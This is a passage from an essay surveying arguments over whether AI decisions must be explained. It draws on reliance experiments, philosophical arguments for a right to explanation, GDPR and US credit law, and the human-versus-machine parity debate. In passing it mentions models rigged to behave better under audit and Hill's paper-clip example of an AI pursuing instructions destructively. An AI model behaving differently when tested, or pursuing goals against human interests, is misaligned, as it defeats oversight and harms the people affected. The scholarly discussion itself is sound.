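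People can also ignore good advice. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the verdict of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answers. Although they earned more for each correct answer, they were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it. Buijsman attributes this to stubbornness, because participants kept their own answer in 72% of their disagreements with the system.

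That can't fully explain the result. A participant who never changed an answer would have stayed at 55.5% accuracy. If the participants' errors were unrelated to the system's, and they had switched to its answer in a random 28% of disagreements, they would have reached about 64%. So either they switched in the wrong cases, or the system's accuracy was below 86% on the reviews they saw. The experiment still supports Buijsman's main point, because nobody could tell from the 86% figure how the decisions would turn out.

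Telling users how accurate the software is may have little effect on how often they follow it. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman reports, people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people who were told it was 60% accurate agreed with it 75% of the time. Feedback on the model's actual performance had some effect, but people who saw it get only 55% of cases right still agreed with it about three-quarters of the time. These were laypeople doing short online tasks, and professionals may do better. Even so, users have to decide about individual cases, and a track record only measures average performance.

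Buijsman also argues that explanations help people contest mistakes and prevent more of them. An applicant who finds that a lender has her income wrong can object without knowing how the network works. But if the network has the right facts and uses them badly, for example by treating a year of parental leave like a year of unemployment, she needs to know that before she can object. Developers also find it hard to prevent further errors when they don't know the cause of the first. The cause was easy to guess when Tesla's software took the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, but most errors are subtler.

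This second argument is weaker than the first, as Buijsman partly admits. Even when developers know why a network fails, their main remedy is to retrain it on different data, so he concedes that targeted repairs may be wishful thinking. Newer methods can isolate parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, but changing those parts doesn't always have the intended effect. With the additive pneumonia model, by contrast, developers could find the asthma term and delete it.

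### Whether explanations improve the use of advice

Explanations help with the first problem only if they raise *p* or *q*, and the usual kinds mostly haven't. Buijsman cites experiments by Hase and Bansal, Wang and Yin, van der Waa and colleagues, and Nagendran and colleagues, in which showing participants attributions or counterfactuals along with a system's output improved their reliance on the system and their overall performance little or not at all. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more willing to accept any advice, which would raise *p* but lower *q*.

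Buijsman doesn't think these results count against explanation as such. In some of the studies, participants who had seen explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case. If understanding a system means being able to predict it better, these participants hadn't understood it, and the experiments don't show what effect understanding would have had. This is a reasonable reading, but it gives regulators no reason to require attributions from lenders or hospitals, since those are the explanations that made little difference.

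Results are more encouraging when the explanation makes the answer easier to check. Suppose a program reports that 391 is not a prime number. Checking that from scratch takes a while, but if the program also gives the factors, 17 and 23, anyone can check it in a few seconds without knowing how the program found them. Buijsman describes two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), that used explanations designed to make checking easier for a particular task. In both, overreliance fell and overall performance improved. De Jong and colleagues gave only partial explanations, so that participants had to do some of the thinking themselves.

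In a 2024 study by Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on it significantly more. This was efficient while the chatbot was accurate, but they kept relying on it as much when its accuracy dropped, and those who had relied on it most did worst overall. Explanations seemed to reduce this risk. They also take time to read, so whether they are worth including depends on how often the chatbot fails and how serious its failures are.

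These are only a few studies, and most decisions are harder to check than the factors of a number. A highlighted patch on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the patch is cancer. The explanation "low risk, because the patient has asthma" is much easier to check, at least for a doctor, though a layperson might well have believed it.

### Robbins's catch

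Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that some decisions need reasons, but thinks it is a mistake to demand them from AI in general. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the action and the harm it might do, regardless of who or what performs it. For example, Robbins would expect a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing.

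It follows that a good track record is enough when little harm can result. Robbins gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it can't do harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But he notes Seumas Miller's worry that operators may come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. The software could then do harm that the accuracy figures wouldn't show.

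For decisions that do need reasons, Robbins argues that demanding explanations makes machine learning redundant wherever those explanations would be useful. A machine-learning system might refuse a loan and give as its reasons that the applicant is short and lives in the wrong neighbourhood. This explanation is useful only if someone at the bank knows that these are bad reasons. But someone who knows which considerations should count could write them into an ordinary program, and then the bank wouldn't need machine learning. Robbins concludes that organisations should use conventional automation for such decisions instead of opaque systems.

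The catch is weaker than it looks. A banker may know that income and missed payments are both relevant without knowing that one missed payment should cancel out £5,000 of income, as it did in the points formula. Data are a good source for that number. It is also easier to recognise a bad reason than to list all the good ones in advance. The pneumonia researchers hadn't written down "asthma must not lower the risk", but they knew something was wrong as soon as they saw the rule. Robbins accepts that an explanation might reveal a consideration nobody had thought of, which researchers could then test and add to an ordinary program. This is sensible for a few named factors, but nobody can write out by hand what a network has learned about the texture of a mammogram.

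Robbins would often not require an explanation when software classifies images. Software that classifies moles as malignant or benign needs no reasons, he says, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, and dermatologists find it hard to put into words what a malignant mole looks like. The point about biopsies applies only to false positives. A false negative may leave a melanoma untreated, which is much more serious. The software also does worse on dark skin. Robbins treats this as a question of how well it performs on different groups, which is also Krishnan's point. That seems correct here, because an explanation of a single result would not have revealed the problem.

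### Keeping the opaque output out of the reasons

Buijsman concedes to his opponents that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite the difficulties with reliance and correction, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate, explainable one. But he doubts that this will happen often when people have to either follow the system's answer or overrule it. A hospital could check whether it happens by measuring the decisions its doctors make with the software, rather than the software's accuracy alone.

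He proposes giving the software a different job, so that people can explain the final decision without mentioning its output. One system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor then decides based on the test results and can explain them to others. In a Swedish breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and women flagged by either had further assessment. The programme found more cancers with less work, and the software didn't influence how the radiologist read the scan.

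The third example is a health insurer. Its software pays claims that score above a threshold, and the company regularly checks the ones it has paid. An employee assesses the rest without AI assistance, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it. Buijsman accepts a track record as justification for the automatic payments. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, is less permissive. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, though not against unexplained medical AI in general.

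The insurer's arrangement works because the software acts alone only when it approves a claim, and claimants rarely want to know why they have been paid. The same arrangement would be harder to make in a screening programme that let software clear low-risk scans, because a woman whose cancer was missed would want an explanation for a decision the software had made alone.

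## What people subject to a decision are owed

Buijsman and his opponents disagree about how to get good outcomes, but people might want reasons even from a system that is nearly always right, and think they are entitled to them. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its details were confidential, so teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone who could tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain, and an accuracy figure would not have answered her question.

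### Planning and contesting

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, discusses Bax's case and argues that people have a right to explanations because of their interest in *informed self-advocacy*. This is the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs, to plan around their rules beforehand, and to contest their mistakes afterwards. The argument is roughly this:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them and they can't reasonably avoid it.
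2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Explanations don't cost too much to provide.
5. Therefore people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

None of the premises depends on the system being inaccurate. The loan applicant who scored 58 when she needed 60 could have arranged her bills differently if she had known that a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points. If she learns this afterwards, she can object that the missed payment was somebody else's. A very accurate lender makes few such mistakes, but she can't tell whether it made one in her case unless she is told the reason for the decision.

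The right to an explanation covers private firms if they distribute something people can hardly do without, such as credit, but it doesn't apply when little is at stake. Vredenburgh thinks that to contest a decision, a person needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, she needs to know the rule and something about what generally leads to the result it rewards. She usually doesn't need to know an official's private motives or how her data passed through a network.

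The third premise needs defending, because evidence of wrongdoing might protect people just as well as explanations. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test that the employers used. Nobody explained the rejections, but his father used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. His father was a retired lawyer, though, and most applicants would not know that "red" gave them anything to complain about. Similarly, an applicant rejected because of her credit score can't easily object unless she knows that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, and that it is probably a poor one.

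### Legitimate power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from what citizens are owed by anyone who governs them. To govern, in this sense, is to settle, apply and enforce the rules of an institution. A social media company that decides which posts to remove is governing its users. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments and companies use opaque systems to govern people.
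2. Outside exceptional cases, such power is permissible only if those who hold it have a right to it and follow proper procedures, as well as using it for good ends.
3. They meet these conditions only if citizens can find out whether they do.
4. Citizens can find this out only if the people in power can explain their decisions.

People who govern with opaque systems therefore owe explanations to the political community as a whole. A person directly affected by a decision is owed an explanation mainly as a member of that community.

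Lazar defends the second premise with the example of a wise and kind dictator, whom people still have good reason to overthrow. This example is also the reply to London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation. Lazar accepts that most patients would choose an unexplained treatment that works better, but thinks medicine is unusual. Researchers can test treatments in trials, and patients can generally trust their doctors, who want the same thing they do. These conditions are often missing elsewhere. For example, if a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody will know whether that defendant would have been arrested again if released.

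The third premise is the most doubtful. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of the constables orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar concludes that the constable has no authority over you, because she can't show that she is a constable. One could instead say that she has authority but you have a good excuse for ignoring her. The argument doesn't need the claim that she lacks authority, though. If citizens can't tell when officials break the rules, they can't hold them to the rules or replace them, and that is a serious fault in a democracy even if the officials are behaving well.

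Whether a particular lender governs its applicants is also debatable. In a town with ten lenders that use different formulas, none has much power over anyone. Vredenburgh similarly argues that people need less detailed explanations from each lender when lenders use a variety of scoring models.

### Is information about the system enough?

According to Lazar, citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data developers trained it on, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a decision, and who made the choices behind it. Organisations can provide all this without explaining how a neural network works internally, and they need only be able to explain their decisions when called on. A lender could therefore meet these requirements without telling any applicant why she received her particular score.

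Vredenburgh also thinks that general information is often enough, and gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system for finding people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in six months, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other six. The system would assign her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, and she might be told to repay money she was entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what was wrong with their debt notices without an individual explanation.

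This works when the rule is faulty. But the loan applicant's problem is that a reasonable rule was applied to somebody else's missed payment. She will discover the error only if she can see her own data.

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that a right to either kind of explanation is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. The paper accepts that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but holds that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. That doesn't seem decisive. Most criminal convictions are sound, yet every convicted person should be able to appeal, because nobody can pick out the unsound ones in advance. The comparison would fail, though, if a cheaper safeguard, such as regular audits, caught the same errors.

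### Reasons that people can't use

An explanation may be too complicated to understand, or so simple that it is no longer true. An organisation could tailor each explanation to the person who asks, but that would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a short description of the rules and free access to an expert who can help them use it. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to give this kind of help. After the state automated its eligibility process, people received "failure to cooperate" notices and had nobody to ring who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign.

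Free experts work well when the rules are merely long, but less well when the system is opaque, because the experts can't read the rules either. Vredenburgh suggests that organisations could keep using a complex model to make decisions and explain them with a simpler model that imitates it. But Rudin objects that such imitations can be right for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor basis for planning.

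Vredenburgh accepts that it may be impossible to summarise some systems accurately, and proposes rules that depend on the stakes. If a high-stakes system distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules, the organisation must not use it. If it distributes benefits, a rougher explanation will do, provided it leaves competitors on an equal footing. Taylor (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Judging outcomes would protect groups from a system that treats them badly, but it would do little for someone who wants to know what to do differently next year.

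### Gaming

If applicants know the rules, some will raise their scores without becoming better risks. In the points formula, someone could gain a point by staying registered at her parents' address after moving out. Vredenburgh replies that organisations should explain what causes good outcomes rather than which stand-ins the formula counts. An applicant who pays off a debt after learning that overstretched borrowers tend to default has raised her score honestly. But to plan well, she also needs to know which stand-ins the lender counts, such as years at an address, because her score depends on them.

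Lazar replies that organisations can explain such systems to elected representatives in private. An army should explain its targeting to the legislators who oversee it, but not to the enemy. The same arrangement seems right for detecting tax fraud. But it doesn't help a taxpayer whom the software has wrongly flagged, so she would need some other way to challenge the result.

### Justification instead of explanation

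Lazar argues that people are owed more than a good reason for a decision, because a justification shows only that the decision was right, not how the decision-makers reached it or whether they were entitled to make it. People need explanations most when a decision was *not* justified. Suppose a lender turns an applicant down because of her race, and later works out that she couldn't have afforded the repayments. The justification is sound, but she still has a complaint about how the lender decided, and she won't know to make it if she hears only the justification.

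An explanation without a justification is also inadequate, because it gives the applicant no reason to accept the rule. Vredenburgh avoids this problem by holding that people are owed the reasons for the rule too.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people *consideration*, which involves duties about both what they find out and how they act on it. They argue that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. On this view, the wrong is in how the decision-maker treated the person, so an explanation afterwards might not put it right.

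### The European right

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to Vredenburgh's position on contesting. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The decisions must be based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. (Since a 2023 ruling about the German company SCHUFA, producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision.)

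In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what this information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

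The Court of Justice held that the company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them. The company has this duty even if its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people couldn't understand it. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had taken a different approach. The expert thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that got the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

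The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation from a model that only imitates the real one. The court also said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why its real assessment differed from the favorable score it had sent her.

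Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The court ruled that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see the method. An Austrian court had found in her favour in October 2019, but it took more than five years to establish what that entitled her to.

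Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR leaves out. As adopted in 2024, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including ones for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, even if an employee makes the final decision. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by Agent Liability EU, says the duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system, not the one that built it. A bank therefore can't send her to its software supplier, and would be wise to get the necessary information before buying. The Act's obligations for these high-risk systems now start in December 2027, according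 to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that turn someone down to state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't just say that her score was too low. But it doesn't have to say how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

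The official commentary on the Act's regulation allows several ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who barely passed, or with all applicants. The applicant with 58 points did at least as well as the average applicant on income, missed payments and address, so the second method would find no reasons to put in her refusal notice.

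In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that interprets these rules, said in a circular that they apply in full to complex algorithms. If a model is too opaque for a lender to identify the specific reasons, the lender can't lawfully use it for credit decisions. In 2023 the agency added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. A new administration can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and its regulation.

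Lenders don't have to defend their rules in the notices. The notices help applicants spot wrong data and do some planning, but an applicant who reads "length of residence" won't learn why moving house should count against her.

### A secret score in a sentencing hearing

American defendants have had less protection in at least one important case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed against a six-year sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the public records and questionnaire answers used to calculate the score, and that the score hadn't determined the sentence. But it required future reports that included a score to warn judges about the system's limits, including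 that its method was secret.

As Stewart (2026) objects in *Beyond Explanation*, Loomis couldn't find out how COMPAS weighted his answers or compare himself with similar defendants. A warning wouldn't have helped him do either. The court could have asked to see the method in private, much as the Court of Justice later required for credit scores. If COMPAS is secret rather than opaque, as Rudin thinks, only commercial confidentiality prevented an explanation.

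### Testing the system instead

Stewart argues that even a good explanation leaves people unable to check a decision, and proposes *evidentiary rights*. If an algorithm contributed to a refusal, the applicant could ask within 30 days to test the version that was used. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the new scores, but not the model's inner workings. The applicant would choose which changes to test, whereas the organisation chooses which change to report in a counterfactual explanation.

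Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 0.73 and she needs 0.80. The table compares what she would receive under each system.

| Rule | What she would receive | What she couldn't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US adverse-action notice | "Missed payments" and "length of residence" | How much each one mattered |
| GDPR Article 15 | Her data, how the lender used them, and perhaps one change that would have raised her score to 0.80 | Changes that the lender didn't mention |
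| AI Act Article 86 | The score's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made it | Whether other data would have changed the score |
| Evidentiary rights | New scores for applications she has altered herself | Why the model gives those scores |

She might begin by removing a missed payment that wasn't hers. If the score rises to 0.82, she knows that the mistake cost her the loan. Next she restores the payment and changes only her postcode, and gets 0.79. This isn't enough for approval, but Stewart would also allow an appeal if a change that shouldn't matter moves someone close to the threshold by more than five percentile points. If 0.73 is at the 52nd percentile, 0.79 at the 58th and the threshold at the 60th, she has moved six. She could then appeal, provided that regulators had listed postcode among the things that shouldn't matter. (All these numbers except 0.73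 and 0.80 are invented.)

The lender would have to justify its use of postcodes, and someone independent would judge whether the justification was good enough, so she could still lose. People with evidentiary rights still need reasons, and these rights help them find out which ones to ask for.

The tests also favour applicants close to the threshold. Someone who scores 0.79 can cross it with a trivial change, while someone who scores 0.60 could have lost 0.15 because of her postcode and would still be refused without that penalty. Stewart reduces this problem with a further rule that a shift of more than 15 percentile points is always a ground for appeal. Companies could also cheat by making the model behave better during tests, as carmakers did with emissions, so Stewart proposes unannounced audits. Applicants trying to game the system could not map a complex model in 50 attempts, but they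 might easily map the points formula.

Stewart's evidence comes from 168 legal disputes over algorithms between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had been resolved. People won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they obtained some evidence about how the system behaved, and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

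Stewart acknowledges that these figures can't show that access to evidence wins cases. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case is already strong. When it was unclear how to classify someone's access, Stewart counted it as partial if the person could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that probably have better cases anyway. One person did all the classifying, and the totals don't quite agree: one table lists ten failures without access and another lists twelve. The disputes do show that people can receive a detailed explanation and still have no evidence they can use in court.

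### What people make of explanations

Vredenburgh's argument assumes that people can use explanations, but researchers have more often asked whether explanations make a decision seem fair. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments, run in a laboratory and online. Participants read about imaginary people whom an algorithm had refused a loan or a promotion, charged more for car insurance, moved off an overbooked flight, or locked out of a bank account. Each decision came with one of four styles of explanation, such as a list of how strongly each input had counted or a description of a similar past case.

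The style of explanation mattered mainly to participants who saw several styles and could compare them. When participants saw the same style throughout, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect it had. Real applicants usually get only one explanation, so its style may matter less to them than what the decision is about. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain these decisions. Some participants had objections that no explanation would have resolved. They disliked being judged by generalisations about other people, which the paper's title describes as being reduced to a percentage.

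The participants had nothing at stake, and someone who has just lost access to her bank account might read an explanation much more carefully. Schmude and colleagues' interviews about the Austrian jobseeker algorithm had more encouraging results, but those participants didn't have to find an error in their own case either.

A regulator also shouldn't choose explanations by how fair they make a decision seem. Binns and colleagues deliberately didn't test how faithfully each style of explanation conveyed the model's logic, and they warn that a style might make decisions seem fairer by exploiting people's biases. A better experiment would put a mistake in some applicants' files, such as a missed payment that wasn't theirs, and count how many of those applicants found it.

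## Whether machines should explain themselves better than people do

A loan officer who refuses an applicant might tell her that her income looked too unsteady. She can dispute this, but nobody can examine the officer's thinking to check whether the real reason was her income or something else, such as her clothes. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people accept reasons like this from officials every day, so they have no good grounds to demand more from machines.

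They support a right to an explanation but object to the idea that an explanation has to reveal the machine's inner workings. A committee of Britain's House of Lords came close to this idea in 2018, when it said that AI with a substantial impact on someone's life must be able to give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks.

The argument is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels of explaining behaviour. One can describe a thing's physics, describe its design, or treat it as an agent and cite its beliefs and aims. Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Those reasons explain her decision, and a description of her neurons would only make it harder to understand. Judges and officials explain their decisions at the same level. Zerilli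 and colleagues conclude that software should offer the nearest equivalent, such as a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation.

On this view, the standard of explanation should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. One objection is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people, but a supreme court's rulings can too. Another is that officials can lose their jobs for bad decisions, while machines can't. Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines don't need such incentives because they have no motive to misbehave. This may be true of the software, but the company that sells it can still profit from hiding how it works.

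They allowed one exception, for AI that became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. A stricter standard would then probably be justified, because regulation could aim for the best AI can do. They didn't extend this reasoning to transparency because, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

### How well people know their own reasons

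The parity argument depends on people being fairly opaque. The best-known evidence is a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When the researchers asked why, none of them mentioned the position of the stockings.

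In an earlier experiment, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a dummy pill before a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They told some participants that the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, which shocks also cause. These participants tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks, presumably because they attributed their symptoms to the pill. But only 3 of the 12 said they had done so. A typical answer was that the participant might have got used to shocks while building radios as a teenager.

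People can also credit the wrong influence. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen a useless hint, and all of them said it had helped.

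In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would defend choices they hadn't made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they reported later. The rest of the time they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. This is called *choice blindness*.

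The experiments show that sincere reasons can be false, but not how often, because the researchers picked influences that people had no cause to suspect. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that people have some access to the causes of their behaviour, and found clear evidence of it when they reanalysed one of the studies by Nisbett's group. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics have confused a decision process with its causes. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position influenced her. That is a fair defence of introspection, but it wouldn't help the loan applicant, who wants to know what influenced the officer.

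Officials may explain their decisions more reliably than shoppers do, since they often apply written criteria and keep notes. But Zerilli and colleagues cite a review that found prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors. If human reasons are this unreliable, one could also conclude that people should face a stricter standard, such as having to score an application against fixed criteria before they discuss it.

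### When the design matters

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

Sometimes only a system's design can explain what it did, as when it malfunctions because of a technical detail. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had misreported the plane's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. Described in terms of beliefs and aims, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. But that description doesn't explain how one bad sensor could bring down an airliner, which was possible because the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

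Human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But nobody understands the brain well enough to explain most human decisions this way. Engineers can often find out how a program is built, and they can redesign it much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, so a higher standard should be the default, though serious enough drawbacks could override it.

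The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call *proper black boxes*, systems whose "reasons" nobody can access even when the systems work correctly. For example, a network that recognises dogs might rely on a feature such as *x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅, where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. This feature doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs. A post-hoc method might supply something that sounds like a belief, but nobody could check it against the feature. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that such systems can only be explained at the level of design.

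The airliner case is a good argument for keeping design records and opening them after a failure. It isn't an argument against neural networks, since the system was ordinary software that engineers could read. The black-box case is less convincing. If nobody can say what a feature stands for, an applicant can't learn from its formula why a lender refused her. Such a system seems unable to meet even the human standard, which is a reason not to use it for decisions that require reasons.

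### Reasons as commitments

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) points out that giving a reason can change what a person does next. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has in effect promised to judge other applicants the same way. If she doesn't, people who notice will criticise her. So even if the reason was false at first, it may become true of her later decisions.

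Later experiments on choice blindness give this some support. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had answered a question on public policy. A week later, their views were still shifted towards the false answer, especially if they had given reasons for it.

A separate explanation method does not change the model it describes. If it wrongly attributes a prisoner's high risk score to his age, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A parole officer who gave the same false reason might start paying attention to age.

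If the recruiter rejected someone for her accent but cited her experience, treating experience consistently from then on helps later applicants more than it helps her, since it won't get her the job. Peters also infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons, because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. But few people see enough of a recruiter's decisions to notice an inconsistency. The argument also doesn't apply to interpretable models, since a points formula follows its stated rule more reliably than any recruiter.

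Jocelyn Maclure, whom Peters cites, puts more weight on institutions, arguing that courts have norms and checks that may make up for a judge's poor self-knowledge. Zerilli and colleagues think these checks are weaker than people assume. For instance, appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

### Opaque in unfamiliar ways

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI can be as transparent as people, but argues that the transparency we accept from people is not enough for machines. The hidden part of human decision-making is similar from person to person, and people have long experience of it. AI systems are built in many ways, learn from different data and change quickly, so their hidden processes may produce decisions that no person would make.

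Hill's extreme example is an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do, even one who explained his decisions badly. A less extreme worry is that AI will find new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them, and that plausible reasons will make them harder to spot. The X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" is a mild example of the same problem. A radiologist may not know exactly why a scan worries her, but her colleagues can safely assume that the label isn't the reason.

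This reply is more persuasive than the others because it doesn't require people to be good at explaining themselves. However, Hill accepts that the difference would disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as people are. Extensive testing might therefore partly substitute for transparency, at least for a system that stays the same and keeps receiving similar cases.

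### The human standard as a starting point

Doshi-Velez and Kortz wrote *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) for a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard. The paper also recommends a similar standard for people and machines, but only for the present and for more practical reasons. A lower standard for machines would let organisations avoid their duties by leaving decisions to software. A higher one would require developers to spend money, and perhaps give up accuracy, to provide explanations that the law doesn't require from anyone else.

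The law doesn't require people to explain every decision, because explanations take time. Doshi-Velez and Kortz find that society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when it would be useful to know about an error, and when there is some reason to suspect one. These conditions are matters of degree, and there are exceptions. An American judge must explain a criminal sentence, but a jury doesn't have to explain its verdict, partly because having to do so might expose jurors to public pressure to make popular but legally wrong decisions. That reason doesn't apply to software, which isn't affected by public pressure.

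The condition about suspicion can disadvantage people like the loan applicant, who had no reason to suspect that her file contained someone else's missed payment.

When the law requires an explanation, the explanation usually has to state the main factors in the decision, whether changing one would have changed the result, or why two similar cases came out differently. Software can provide this information without anyone understanding its inner workings. An explanation of the decision about one applicant should also correctly predict the system's decision on every application that differs only slightly from that applicant's. Anyone with access to the system can test this on as many altered applications as they like.

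People, however, have the advantage that they can usually answer an unexpected question about a decision afterwards. Developers have to plan for a system's explanations by storing the right records and deciding which concepts it should be able to report on. For example, a lender that never recorded its applicants' ages will struggle to find out whether its model has been using something else as a stand-in for age.

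Systems can be tested, which also weakens the assumption that machines can't be more transparent than people. A standard that took testing into account would require no more of the explanation itself, but would require someone to check that the explanation was true.

### Why human opacity bothers people less

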